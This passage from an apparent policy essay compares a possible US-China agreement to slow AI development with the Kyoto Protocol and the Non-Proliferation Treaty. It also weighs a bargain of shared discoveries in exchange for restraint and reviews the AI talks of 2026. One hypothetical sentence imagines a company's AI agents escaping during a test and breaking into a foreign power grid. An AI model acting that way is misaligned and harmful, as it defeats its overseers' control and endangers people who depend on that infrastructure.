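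Developed countries as a group met the target for 2000, but mainly because industry had collapsed in the former Soviet bloc. American emissions rose by about a seventh. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for developed countries only. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China, which had no target, became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006. Rich countries later promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020 and reached that sum two years late.

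The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 put the more immediate duty on the followers. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they would get help with civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no date.

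The followers have mostly kept their side of the bargain, though several countries cheated or stayed outside the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but even now only nine do, partly because America promised to defend its allies. The leaders have done less. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

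Leaders did less than either treaty called for, and they most neglected the duties that nobody could enforce. An AI treaty that required China to stop now in return for American restraint later would have the same fault. One that bound only the United States would probably fail in the Senate, as the Kyoto Protocol would have. A limit on the pace of AI should therefore bind both countries from the same day, even if their other duties differ.

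Climate policy is an imperfect guide to AI policy because a country that cuts its emissions first may pay more for energy, but it doesn't have to fear that a rival will use the opportunity to dominate it. But a climate agreement needs nearly every large economy, while two countries could together slow most frontier AI development.

### Paying the follower in technology

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager describe a pact in which the leader shares discoveries in exchange for the laggard's restraint. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

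A leader can dissuade a laggard from racing by sharing discoveries when cash payments would fail. A laggard that stopped research in return for yearly payments would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expected this would refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

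An invented example, not taken from their model, shows how a gap that is too large or too small can rule out a bargain when being first is very valuable. Winning is worth 100 to either state. If both race, each loses an expected 5 for every ten percentage points of the laggard's chance of winning, because a closer contest makes both more careless. A laggard that races also gains 15 from everyday uses of what it develops, even if it loses.

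Under the bargain, the laggard gives all this up in exchange for discoveries from the leader. The leader loses as much by sharing them as the laggard gains. The leader has discoveries worth 35 that it can share without handing over the dangerous technology.

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Least it would accept | Most the leader would share | Is a bargain possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (large gap) | 20 | 15 | No |
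| 30% | 30 | 35 | Yes |
| 50% (no gap) | 40 | 35 | No |

If the leader is far ahead, the laggard is too weak a threat for the leader to grant what it asks. If the two are level or nearly so, the laggard's chance of winning is worth more to it than anything the leader can safely offer.

Nobody knows whether a gap of six and a half months is within the limits for AI. If China depends on American chips, models and methods as heavily as ChinaTalk estimates, stricter controls could widen the gap until Washington felt no need to bargain. The United States may also have less to offer than it once did if Chinese companies no longer want its second-best chips.

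Useful and dangerous applications are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can often tell a power station from a weapons programme, although the two overlap. A general AI model that helps to design medicines may also help to design pathogens, so sharing it for its benefits could mean sharing the dangers too. It would be safer to share methods for testing and securing models, finished medicines and other results of AI research.

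### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). When they met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

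In a speech in November, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said neither side should have illusions about their differences.

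Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA found no mention of this agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

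A warning line could be useful. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But nothing the governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Days before the meeting, his administration had introduced controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

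The United States is better placed to make the next offer. It could share methods for testing and securing models without giving up much of its lead, just as it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing could backfire if China had been holding back only because its systems were unsafe, but Chinese companies already release frontier models. Washington could also offer to relax some chip controls if both countries limit the most dangerous research at the same time and let each other check compliance.

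China can act without waiting for an American offer. It could stop its companies from using fraudulent accounts to copy American models, or require outside tests before they release a model that they can't withdraw afterwards. Either step would make it harder for Washington to argue that Chinese conduct leaves it no choice. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
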